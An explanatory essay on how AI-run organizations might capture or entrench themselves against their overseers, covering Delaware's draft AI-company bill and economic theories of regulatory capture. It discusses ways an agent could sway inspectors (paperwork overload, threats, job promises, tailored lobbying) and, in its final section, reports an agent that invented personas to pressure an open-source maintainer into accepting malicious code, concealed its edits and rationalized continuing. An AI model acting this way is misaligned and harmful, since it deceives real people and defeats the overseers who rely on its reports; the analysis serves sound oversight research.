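# How AI-run organizations could gain influence over their own overseers

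## AI-run organizations and who oversees them

An AI-run organization is a company, agency or other body that people own or supervise but where AI agents make the routine decisions. An AI agent is software that takes actions toward a goal, such as ordering stock or signing a contract, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. Such organizations are new and still rare. One is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes how an agent named Luna handles the shop's inventory and prices and hires its employees.

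Like any other business, an AI-run one answers to people who can correct it. Owners can replace its managers, auditors can refuse to sign its accounts, regulators can fine it, and courts, legislators and reporters have other powers. Companies run by humans have long tried to influence these people, lawfully and otherwise, and much research covers how they do it and how well it works. Researchers know much less about AI-run organizations. Anyone who applies the older findings to them has to check each time whether the mechanism depends on human managers and their motives.

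### The basic terms

An organization's principal is the person or body it is supposed to act for. For a shop like Andon Market, that is the owner. An overseer is anyone with the power to inspect, correct, sanction or expose the organization, such as the city's health inspector. An owner who reads the accounts is both principal and overseer, but most overseers protect someone other than the owner, as the health inspector protects customers.

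Drift occurs when an organization's conduct moves away from what its human principals direct or would approve. Suppose a shop's owner tells the agent to build a loyal neighborhood clientele, but after a year of chasing monthly sales figures, the shop is pushing whatever carries the highest margin, though nobody decided that it should. Catching such drift is a large part of an overseer's job.

Capture occurs when an organization causes a lasting shift in its overseer's decisions, toward the organization's interests and away from those of the people the overseer should protect. For example, an inspector is captured if she goes easy on a restaurant year after year because its owner keeps hinting at a well-paid job. She is not captured if she passes the kitchen because it is clean, or if she is merely lazy, since the restaurant did nothing to make her lazy.

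Entrenchment is action that makes an organization or its managers harder to correct, replace or shut down. An agent that keeps all the supplier records in a form only it can use has entrenched itself, whatever its reasons. Corporate political activity means lawful efforts by firms to influence public policy, including lobbying, donations and comments on proposed rules. One example is a grocers' association writing to the city council to oppose a packaging rule. Such a letter is often useful to the council, which needs to hear how the rule would work in practice. But it can also be one step in a capture, and readers can't tell from the letter alone whether it is.

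### Why influence over an overseer is unlike other misconduct

Economists often model deterrence as Gary Becker did in a 1968 article on crime and punishment. A firm breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance that an overseer finds the breach and acts on it and *F* is the penalty. If the penalty is $1 million and the chance is one in two, the expected penalty is $500,000, so a breach worth $200,000 does not pay. If the firm can reduce the chance to one in ten, the expected penalty falls to $100,000 and the breach pays. So does every other breach that carries the same penalty and is worth between $100,000 and $500,000, including breaches nobody at the firm has thought of yet. A firm that makes an inspector more lenient therefore lowers the expected penalty for all the offenses that inspector checks for, not just one, such as selling spoiled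 food.

Capturing an overseer also makes the public record less useful as evidence. A captured inspector reports few violations, but an honest inspector of an organization that follows the rules does too, so the record looks much the same in both cases. Other misconduct leaves the means of discovery intact, and someone may eventually use them.

The deterrence half of this applies only partly to AI-run organizations. A fine deters an AI agent only to the extent that it counts against the agent's goal or worries the owner. The discovery half probably matters more for these organizations, though this is conjecture. In a company with many employees, one of them may notice drift and object or call a reporter, but an organization with few or no employees depends largely on outsiders to notice it.

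### Why no malice is needed

An AI-run organization could try to influence its inspector even if it has nothing to hide. Suppose an agent runs a shop and its goal is for the shop to pass its inspections. Its score is the inspector's verdict, *J*(*x*), where *x* is the shop's conduct and *J* is the way she judges it. The agent can raise the score by improving *x*, for instance by cleaning the kitchen, or by changing *J*, for instance by giving the inspector so much paperwork that looking closely becomes tiresome, or by backing a lenient colleague for her job. If the agent is looking for the easiest way to raise its score, it has no reason to prefer improving *x* to changing *J* unless something else in its goal or training distinguishes them.

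An AI agent has an incentive to influence its overseer if its score depends on the overseer's judgment and some available action would sway that judgment more easily than good conduct would. This holds even if the agent doesn't want power or bear the overseer any ill will. AI researchers call the general pattern reward tampering, in which a system raises its reward by interfering with the process that assigns it.

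A compliance manager whose bonus depends on clean reports faces the same choice, so the point applies to people as well as software. Selection can also produce the result without anyone choosing it. If a thousand shops deal with inspectors in slightly different ways, the ones whose habits happen to make inspectors more lenient keep their permits and grow, and other shops copy them.

The argument shows that such influence is possible, but not how often it would occur. Developers train agents to refuse bribery and deceit, and an agent with firm scruples would clean a restaurant's kitchen rather than bribe or deceive the health inspector. But much influence over overseers involves neither bribery nor deceit. Sending officials a steady supply of accurate, helpful, one-sided information breaks no rule, and a well-behaved agent may see no reason to stop. How today's agents behave toward the people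 who judge them has to be tested by experiment.

### States and companies that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a broader version of the case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that people could lose influence over human institutions without any AI system rebelling. Economies, cultures and states have stayed roughly in line with human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI does the work more cheaply, that need goes away, and people lose an informal source of leverage. A state that draws its taxes from AI-run companies has less reason to care what its citizens want, and if its clerks and police are AI systems, human clerks and police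 can no longer stop it by refusing orders. Losses in one area can also worsen losses in another. Companies can use economic power to shape laws and public opinion, and the new laws then favor them further.

Inspectors and legislators have formal powers, but an organization heeds them partly because it depends on people who side with them.

A serious objection is that power in modern societies often comes from legal rights rather than economic usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote, own shares and collect pensions, and governments seek their support. Norway gets part of its income from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and it remains a democracy. If humans keep the votes and the shares, and AI agents carry out instructions faithfully, people could become economically useless and still stay in charge. They could also use AI to monitor other AI.

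The objection is strong against any claim that automation automatically leads to disempowerment, but property rights have to be enforced. Pensioners keep their pensions because courts, regulators and legislatures uphold the rules, and today people with a stake in those rules staff all of these bodies. Norway, likewise, had sound institutions before it had oil. The reassurance therefore holds as long as overseers stay independent of the organizations they oversee, and the two sides disagree about whether they would. Neither side has much direct evidence, since no economy has yet run mainly on AI labor.

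### Delaware's draft bill

Quinn reports that Delaware officials have drafted a law to create a new kind of company with an AI agent as its legal manager, and that nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, are registered in the state. The Delaware Department of State first announced the plan in July 2025, in *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). A regulatory sandbox lets firms test something for a limited time, with some rules lifted and officials watching. According to the annual report of the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), a subcommittee worked on the framework while the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, formed a separate group to investigate possible structures.

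The resulting 36-page text, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026 and is still a draft, despite its formal title. Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that no one had yet introduced it in the legislature. The local news outlet Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027.

An Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) must have an AI agent as its manager, and the agent works without routine human supervision. If the company loses its agent, the owner may run it while looking for another, but a court may dissolve the company after 30 days without one.

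A single owner, whom the draft calls the member, oversees the agent. The member is either an individual or a Delaware business entity other than an AIC. It provides the capital and has strong powers, since it may read every record, change the agent's training and dissolve the company at will. But the draft provides for no board of directors or co-owners and does not require an outside auditor, so the owner is the only overseer left of those inside an ordinary large corporation.

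The draft law would presume that the agent knows whatever it can derive from its abilities and training, and that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. The agent must also document each action it takes in a signed record. If the agent has drifted, its own account is weak evidence. The draft partly addresses this by requiring the owner to keep all business records of the test, including everything the agent takes in or puts out, for at least two years after the company leaves the sandbox. An official with enough time and staff could compare the signed account with these records.

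A committee with ten voting members admits companies and supervises them. The Secretary of State chairs it, and the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission are members because of their offices. Delaware's governor appoints two lawyers and two people with experience in developing or implementing AI, and the Secretary of State appoints the last two members. Whoever appointed these six can remove them at any time. Four legislators also attend but cannot vote. Because the governor appoints the Secretary of State too, the governor directly or indirectly chooses seven of the ten voting members. Decisions need six votes, so anyone wishing to influence the committee would have only a few people to persuade.

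The two AI seats are hard to fill with independent people, because most of those who understand AI agents well enough to judge them work for firms that build or sell them, or may want to later. The draft has no clause barring applicants' employees or investors from those seats.

Admission depends largely on documents. The committee asks whether an application contains enough information to show that the applicant understands the product and can test, monitor and terminate it safely. The Secretary of State or a designee, as administrator, has ten business days to review the file and recommend a decision. The committee normally has 30 calendar days from filing to decide, with limited extensions. This is close to the *J*(*x*) of the earlier argument, because a persuasive file wins admission and language models are good at writing those.

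Applicants pay a fee, which must roughly match what the committee and the administrator spend to run and enforce the program. Because the fee is due on application, the committee loses no income by rejecting any one company, but it would lose income if a reputation for strictness kept companies from applying. The state has a larger financial stake. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Spotlight Delaware quotes Patibanda-Sanchez as telling the AI Commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues."

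Reporters and other outsiders would have trouble getting the records they need to check whether the committee was going easy on a company. Records that companies submit are exempt from Delaware's public-records law, and committee members must keep them confidential, though the committee may share them with other agencies, a grand jury or the state auditor. The committee must publish a final report within six months of the end of the last test, but interim reports are optional.

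The draft also exempts the committee's rules and decisions from the state's Administrative Procedures Act, which sets procedures for agencies and lets courts review what they do. The exemption would protect the committee from pressure by lawsuit, because a company could not use the act to delay a suspension in court for years. But it would also keep competitors and consumer groups from using the act to challenge a lenient admission, and the public would have no guaranteed chance to comment on the rules.

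The administrator may suspend an owner's participation at once and order the company dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the owner has broken the law, stepped outside the approved test or harmed the state's interests. The owner may appeal to the committee, whose decision is final. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General may also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve a company that is short of capital or acting unlawfully. Applicants must swear that they are technically able to terminate the agent. Each test ends within 24 months, and the whole program ends after 30 months.

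On paper, that is a stronger shutdown power than most regulators have over ordinary companies. But it depends on officials being willing to use it, and the Secretary of State who would hold it has said she wants to move the AIC from the sandbox into permanent law if the tests go well. The committee would also write the final report on its own program.

The draft has no clause on lobbying, donations or gifts. An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking and do whatever is "necessary or convenient" to its stated business, which may well include lobbying for more favorable rules. Other state law fills some of the gap. Criminal and consumer-protection law always apply, and a company must obey every other law from which the committee has not exempted it. But applicants may request exemption from any provision of the state code, and the draft does not expressly exclude lobbying-disclosure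 rules from such requests. The committee seems unlikely to grant that exemption, and the bill's drafters may not have considered political activity at all.

Only the human or corporate owner may sue in the company's name to enforce its rights. This limit may matter more than its drafters intended, because an agent could not sue a critic by itself.

### The dispute over the bill

Supporters point out that AI agents already do business. According to Spotlight Delaware, Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told a June meeting that no one is clearly accountable when an agent's deal goes wrong. The legal scholar Werbach likewise argues in *Agents, Inc* that existing law needs an identifiable actor, a traceable cause and funds to pay for harm, and that these can be missing with AI agents. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez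 (2026) propose giving the agent a legal form, so that its conduct can be traced and an injured party has someone to sue. They warn that without one, the business will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. This traceability is very useful for oversight, because an agent inside an AIC has a registered name, an owner on file and a log, all of which an anonymous agent on a foreign server lacks.

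Critics mostly object to the liability shield, under which the owner is not liable for what the company does as long as the company has adequate capital. The shield does not protect an owner who uses the company for fraud or willful lawbreaking, or who lets it do business that the owner knew, or should have known, fell outside its stated purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the shield too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, replies that any limited liability company protects its owners in this way.

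He is right about the owners, and the draft is stricter than ordinary company law in one respect, because the owner must keep the company funded and creditors can enforce that duty. But the comparison leaves out the manager. A human manager who defrauds a customer or bribes an official can go to prison and lose their home, while an AI manager has no liberty or property to lose. If an AI manager pressured an official unprompted, in the course of its approved business, the company would pay up to the limit of its assets, and quite possibly no person would pay anything. Baker's complaint seems the stronger one, at least until the state specifies how much capital it will require, a figure the draft leaves to the Secretary of State.

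The other criticism concerns who wrote the plan. Nay founded Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software and leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) pointed out that the proposal's public case came from the official who would run the program and the founder whose firm helped design it. Both openly signed the article making that case, and a state that legislates on new technology needs advice from people who build it. By the definitions above, this is corporate political activity, and nothing on the public record shows capture. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the bill.

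On 26 October 2026 Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to request documents on safety assessments and on industry's role in the plan. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Comer cited a lack of transparency as one reason for the inquiry. According to TechSpot, Comer warned that the investigation could lead to a federal law restricting what states may do with AI, and Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

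## How economists explain the capture of regulators

The people who care most about a new business law are usually those it will govern, and in Delaware one of them helped design it. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, built a general account of regulation on this pattern. He argued that, as a rule, industries buy their regulation from politicians, and officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Most economists at the time saw regulation as a public remedy for monopoly and other market failures.

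### Small groups with large stakes

Unlike firms, governments can compel people. An industry with political influence could use it to get cash subsidies, but these would attract new firms that take a share. Stigler therefore expected industries to prefer rules that keep rivals out, hold prices up or handicap substitutes. His example was the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

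Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses so little. Suppose that each year a rule costs 100 million people $2 each and brings ten firms $15 million each. The public loses $200 million and the firms gain $150 million, so the country is worse off. Nobody will spend an afternoon studying a rule to save $2, but each firm could sensibly spend millions to keep it. Elections do little to correct this, since they come rarely and a single vote has to cover hundreds of issues. A politician who turns down ten industries gains little support from voters and faces ten rich opponents.

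The industry provides votes and resources in exchange for the regulation it wants. The resources can be campaign money, but Stigler also listed "contributed services", such as a businessman heading a fund-raising committee. He guessed that legislators who are lawyers get some of their reward as business for their firms. Organizing these contributions is hard because each firm would rather let the others contribute, and small industries often can't manage it at all.

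AI agents could reduce the money and effort needed for both the services and the organizing, though this is inference. Thousands of small AI-run shops might coordinate a campaign that similar human-run shops would never find time for. Consumers could also have their own agents watching for $2 losses, and it is unclear which side would gain more.

### Trucks, barbers and veterinarians

Stigler looked for evidence in the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Trucks competed best over short distances, so if railroads influenced the limits, the strictest ones should have been in states with short rail hauls. Farmers, who owned nearly a million trucks, wanted generous limits, and the general public wanted to protect weak roads.

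Across 48 states, weight limits for four-wheel trucks were higher where farms had more trucks, rail hauls were longer and more of the roads had a good surface. An extra hundred miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. Together the three factors accounted for half of the variation among states. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for only a quarter, and the result for road surface could easily have been due to chance, although Stigler described all three factors as significant.

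Railroad influence could explain this pattern, but so could a concern for safety alone. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that thinly populated states have long rail hauls and that heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. It is difficult to think of a safety reason for the rules in Texas and Louisiana. Both states limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

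Stigler's evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. A license keeps newcomers out of a trade, so he expected a trade to win licensing earlier in states where it had more members and where more of them lived in large cities, since city dwellers are easier to organize. He tested this on 11 occupations, from barbers to embalmers. More than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust." When he pooled the occupations, living in cities still mattered, but the number of members did not. Carrigan and Coglianese add that cities with many practitioners may simply be where customers most need protection from incompetent or dishonest work.

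Veterinarians were the only group in the sample whose customers were a well-defined group, livestock farmers, who could organize against higher fees. States with a lot of livestock licensed veterinarians later. If the farmers' resistance explains the delay, an industry's influence depends heavily on whether any of its opponents have enough at stake to fight.

### Why neither side gets everything

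Stigler mostly wrote as if a single group wins the regulator's favor. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Peltzman showed why a regulator who wants political support would rather divide the benefits between the industry and consumers. The regulator sets the industry's price, *p*. Political support, *M*, falls as the price rises, because consumers resent it, and increases with the industry's profit, *π*, which also depends on the price. The regulator therefore chooses *p* to maximize *M*(*p*, *π*(*p*)).

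A small price increase changes support in two ways. It angers consumers, which changes support by *M*ₚ, a negative number. It also changes profit by *π*′(*p*), and each extra dollar of profit adds *M*_π to support, a positive number. At the best price the two effects cancel, since otherwise the regulator could gain by moving the price up or down:

*M*ₚ + *M*_π · *π*′(*p*) = 0

The first term is negative, so the second must be positive, which requires *π*′(*p*) to be positive. Profit is therefore still rising at the price the regulator picks. A monopolist would raise the price until profit stopped rising, so the industry gets less than a monopolist would take. The regulator stops short of the monopoly price because a small cut near that price costs the industry almost nothing and still pleases consumers. Consumers don't get everything either, provided that the industry's first dollars of profit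 gain more support than the small price rise loses.

For example, suppose a product costs $20 to make and 100 − *p* people buy it at price *p*. Profit is then (*p* − 20)(100 − *p*), and a monopolist would charge $60 and make $1,600. Suppose also that the regulator gains one unit of support for each dollar of profit and loses 40 units for each dollar added to the price. The condition becomes 120 − 2*p* = 40, so the regulator sets a price of $40 and the industry makes $1,200. If consumers were half as sensitive to price, at 20 units per dollar, the price would be $50 and the profit $1,500. If they were twice as sensitive, at 80 units, the price would equal the $20 cost.

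In Peltzman's model, the winning group can also spend money to calm the opposition. An AI-run organization might do this more cheaply than a human-run one, by writing to each customer about that customer's concerns. In the example, that would be a move from 40 units toward 20. Nobody has measured whether such messages would work that well.

Peltzman acknowledged that the equation can't show how far a real price lies from either extreme. He used it instead to predict shifts, for instance that regulation would lean toward producers in depressions and toward consumers when the economy grows.

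### Did Stigler exaggerate?

Carrigan and Coglianese think Stigler's language exaggerated the power of business. Companies often fight costly rules and lose. Within a few years of his article, the United States was removing the barriers to entry in airlines and trucking that he had used as examples, and adopting environmental and consumer rules over industry's objections. They add that he never claimed every large industry gets what it wants, and that influence is a matter of degree. Moss and Carpenter reviewed later research and likewise found that capture is not absolute and takes more than one form.

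Stigler's theory seems good at identifying who has a reason to try to influence a regulator, but much worse at predicting how often they succeed. This limits what anyone can infer from it about AI-run organizations. An agency's apparent leniency may also be innocent. For example, it may inspect firms with clean records less often because that is a good use of its time.

They also criticize Stigler for hardly distinguishing legislators from agency officials. A legislator needs votes, but a health inspector doesn't stand for election. She can offer a restaurant her silence about what she found in its kitchen.

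### The supervisor who can hide evidence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, final version 1986) analyzes this situation with three parties. A principal wants to know how well an agent is performing but can't observe it. A supervisor can, and reports to the principal. ("Agent" is economists' term for the party being supervised and has nothing to do with AI here.) One of Tirole's examples is a shareholder, a manager and a worker. Another is a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter.

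If the supervisor and the agent can't make private deals, the principal can pay the supervisor a flat salary, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie. This doesn't work if private deals are possible. Tirole imagined a production engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. If the worker loses pay for each fault reported, both gain if the engineer reports few faults and they share the pay the worker keeps. In the extreme case, where the principal has no other sign of quality, the engineer's reports become worthless and the principal has no reason to hire her.

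*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) applies the idea to regulation. Congress is the principal, a regulatory agency is the supervisor, and the third party is a monopoly such as a power company. The company's costs are either high or low, and only the company knows which for certain. Sometimes the agency finds proof that they are low. It can show Congress the proof or pretend to have found nothing, but it can't forge proof.

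If Congress doesn't know a company's costs, a low-cost company can pass itself off as a high-cost one and collect a higher payment. The extra profit, Δ, is the most the company would spend to keep its supervisor at the agency silent. Each dollar it spends is worth *k* dollars to the supervisor, where *k* is at most 1, because a bribe can put both sides in prison and most officials would rather have cash than dinners of the same price. The company's best offer is therefore worth *k*Δ to her. If Congress rewards her with at least that much for proof that the company's costs are low, she has no reason to hide it.

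Suppose Δ is $10 million. If *k* is 0.2, the company can spend all of it and still give the supervisor only $2 million in value, so a reward of $2 million keeps her honest. If *k* is 0.6, the reward has to be $6 million, three times as much, even though the secret is worth no more than before.

Rewards of this size are expensive, but Congress can instead make the secret less valuable. Δ is large when the company gets a fixed price that would cover even a high-cost producer. Because the company keeps whatever it saves, a fixed price encourages it to cut costs but also makes pretending to have high costs very profitable. If Congress reimburses most of the company's actual costs, the company has less reason to save and less to gain by pretending.

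Whether the weaker contract is worth it depends on *k*. Say that the agency finds proof half of the time, so that the expected reward is $3 million when *k* is 0.6 and $1 million when *k* is 0.2. A contract that halves Δ also halves these amounts, which saves $1.5 million in the first case and $0.5 million in the second. If the lost efficiency comes to $1 million on balance, Congress should weaken the contract when *k* is 0.6 and pay the reward when it is 0.2. (Laffont and Tirole count only the economic waste caused by raising the tax money, roughly 30 cents per dollar in the United States, since the official is a member of the public too. That makes paying the reward more attractive, but a higher *k* still favors shrinking the rent.)

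In their model, the supervisor never takes a bribe, because Congress designs the rules to prevent it. But those rules lead to weaker contracts, higher prices and less discretion for agencies. The threat of bribery can therefore do a good deal of harm even when no one takes a bribe.

Laffont and Tirole also found that a group has more power if it benefits from Congress's ignorance. The agency can help a group only by hiding information, so a group that wants the truth to come out gains nothing by capturing it. A polluting company and the environmentalists who want it to produce less may both gain from secrecy, because the company can overcharge and Congress cuts output when it is unsure of the company's costs.

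For an AI-run organization, Δ might be very large. If proof of serious drift would lead Delaware's administrator to dissolve a company, hiding the proof is worth all the company's future profit. This complicates Becker's account of deterrence, because a heavier penalty also raises the value of an inspector's silence. Milder and more gradual sanctions would put less pressure on inspectors. This is an inference from the model, and nobody has tested it on AI-run firms.

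The effect on *k* could go either way. An agent that knows what each official likes might waste less on unwanted favors, which would raise *k*. But software tends to leave records, such as those Delaware's draft would make owners keep. A secret deal is riskier for an official if one side of the conversation is on file, and that could lower *k*.

Few companies in rich countries bribe their regulators outright. Laffont and Tirole list subtler rewards, including later jobs, friendship, help for the politicians who oversee the agency, and not criticizing the agency in public. Other researchers have explained how some of these rewards work and identified other kinds of influence that involve no reward.

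### Threats

A firm can also punish officials for acting honestly. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models politicians who want reelection. In the model, they always choose good policies until an interest group gains the ability to harass them. After that, they choose good policies only in some circumstances, and those who give in may be honest and able.

Suppose the company in the earlier example also threatens the supervisor, so that reporting the proof would bring her legal bills and distress she would pay $3 million to avoid. With *k* at 0.2, the reward needed to keep her honest rises from $2 million to $5 million. The company may spend very little, because it doesn't have to carry out a threat that works.

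Dal Bó and Di Tella suggest making harassment more costly and making public office more rewarding, so that politicians have more to lose by giving in. They also argue that voters may be wise to ignore some bad press about a politician's private life. Threats can do damage even if no official yields to them. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that can use both bribes and punishment, and finds that the prospect of punishment keeps able people from seeking office.

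An AI-run organization might lower the cost of each threat. Searching an inspector's past and drafting complaints to her superiors take a person days, but an AI agent could presumably do both in minutes for every inspector in the state. This is an inference only about ability, and a well-trained agent may refuse to intimidate anyone. Some complaints about inspectors are also justified.

### Information and free staff work

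In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff tried to explain why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. This would be a waste if lobbying were mainly a way to persuade legislators or buy their support. Hall and Deardorff argued that legislators care about more causes than they have time for, and that lobbyists help their allies do more. A legislator with 40 hours of staff time and two causes might give each of them 20 hours. If a lobbyist for one cause supplies a draft bill and an analysis that would have taken 15 hours, that cause moves ahead without taking time from the other. The legislator hasn't changed her mind or sold anything, but causes with no lobbyist fall behind.

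Companies can also overload an agency with information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), pointed out that American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on proposed rules, and that courts may overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important comment. Companies therefore have good reason to send in everything they can think of. Public-interest groups can't keep up with the volume and drop out, which leaves the agency talking mostly to industry. In the three-party model, this corresponds to a supervisor who is honest but less likely to find the proof.

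The cost of tailored contact with regulators matters most here, and AI seems most likely to make a difference by lowering it. Suppose a filing takes 50 hours to write and 10 to read, and an agency has 1,000 hours a year for reading. A company would need 5,000 hours of work to use up that reading time. An AI agent could do the work for almost nothing. But the agency could also use AI to read the filings, and might then gain the advantage, since AI can summarize a thousand pages as easily as it can write them. AI would therefore favor the organizations only where overseers adopt it more slowly than the organizations they oversee.

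When contacting officials takes little time, an organization can also reach more of them. A human lobbyist with one free afternoon has to choose whom to see, whereas an AI agent could prepare separate material for each member of the Delaware committee. Secret voting is one defense, and Ernesto Dal Bó, who studied how outsiders capture committees, examined when members should use it. Secrecy makes it harder for an outsider to know which members to reward, but it also makes it harder for the public to know whom to blame for a bad decision.

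### Future jobs

A company that can't safely pay an official now may hire her later. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why this can work better than a bribe. No court would enforce either promise, so the official has to trust the company to keep its word. If the reward is a secret bribe, later officials will never learn whether the company paid it, so the company loses nothing by cheating and she has no reason to trust it. A job is public, so every official can see that lenient predecessors did well, and the company has to keep rewarding them if it wants the next one to be lenient too. The two sides never need to discuss the arrangement, and the company can say, often truthfully, that it hired her for her expertise.

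In their model the company faces a new official in each period and gains *G* whenever it gets permission to produce. With probability *q* the product is unsafe and the official finds proof. Sometimes the proof is impossible to hide, with probability *η*, and otherwise she can hide it at a personal cost of *c*. The company's patience is *δ*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values the next period compared with this one. The largest pay premium it can credibly promise to officials who report no problem is

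*δq*(1 − *η*)*G* / (1 − *δqη*)

If the premium a company can promise is less than *c*, no official will hide anything. De Chiara and Schwarz illustrate the model with *G* = 20, *q* = 0.5, *η* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5. With those values, capture becomes possible once *δ* reaches about 0.23. A company with a *δ* of 0.5 can promise a premium of 1.25, and one with a *δ* of 0.9 can promise 2.8. Frequent dealings have the same effect as patience, because the next official's decision comes sooner. A ban on later employment would remove the temptation, but it would also keep useful expertise out of the industry.

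So the important parameter is *δ*. Human managers retire or change jobs, and some care mainly about this year's bonus. An AI agent could follow the same hiring policy for decades, and if copies of one model ran many companies, officials might come to trust all of them based on what a few had done. Both points are conjecture. There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A company with hardly any employees has few jobs to offer, though it could offer consulting work. Because tests in Delaware's sandbox would be short, a company there could not credibly promise much unless its owner expected to stay in business afterward.

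Tirole had earlier noted that long relationships help people enforce private bargains, and suggested that this is one reason organizations hire outside consultants and governments rotate civil servants. Rotating officials doesn't help much against De Chiara and Schwarz's mechanism, however, because it depends on the company's reputation rather than on its relationships with particular officials.

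### Shared outlook

In the last route, the official does what she thinks is right. James Kwak, a law professor, described it in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), where he asks why American financial regulators were so relaxed before 2008. Part of his answer is that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as their own kind, people they look up to and people they often meet, and for many bank regulators the bankers were all three.

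Rewarding officials for evidence doesn't work against this kind of capture, because an official who shares the industry's assumptions doesn't think she has found any. This kind of capture is also very hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion, since bankers know a lot about banking and a regulator who agrees with them may have listened to good arguments. Kwak's account is plausible, but it could explain almost any lenient decision after the fact, so it needs independent evidence of how the official came to hold her views.

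An AI-run organization has no old school friends at the agency, and officials may not look up to software. But it could give every junior official the patient attention that a bank's executives reserve for senior ones, and so reach many more officials. An outlook could also spread without any contact. If the agency used the same AI model to review a company's conduct as the company used to plan it, both might overlook the same problems. The people the agency is supposed to protect would be equally exposed whatever the cause, but by the definition used here this would be capture only if the company had brought it about, for example by recommending the model.

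## What AI agents have done to people who judge their work

Many of the inferences in the previous section are about what AI agents could do, such as write to every official or search every inspector's past. The clearest evidence so far about whether they would do such things unasked comes from a test of hacking skill that went wrong in July 2026.

### The maintainer who said no

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated computer network. It gave them access to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations unconnected to the test. Seventeen of these actions came from Anthropic's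 model Claude Mythos 5, which acted outside the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone can propose changes and maintainers decide which to accept. The agent looked up the maintainers, invented several people, and used accounts in their names to press one maintainer to approve its change. The Record reports that these accounts endorsed the agent's work. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

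The agent was trying to change the maintainer's judgment (*J* in the earlier notation), because no maintainer would knowingly accept malicious code. It needed only one approval and no lasting leniency, so it wasn't attempting capture.

Nobody had told the agent whether it could deceive people. AISI had not included an instruction against deception because it was unsure whether models with alignment training needed one. In a number of runs, a configuration error also led the agent to believe that the puzzle had no permitted solution. This probably contributed, but in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the puzzle properly.

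In its reasoning, the agent called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed that, the incident would be weak evidence of how it treats real people. AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October 2026, with full results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the scene with a simulated internet. They also edited the summary of past work that an agent relies on during long tasks, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 edits, it still carried on with the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section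 telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the target was staged in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues, who call this motivated reasoning, listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the agent continue its task.

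This weakens any plan to oversee an agent by reading its own account of its actions, which is part of Delaware's draft. An agent that reasons this way would record an attack as a permitted step, and an official reading the entry might see nothing wrong. Anthropic's own monitoring system would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its conduct look acceptable.

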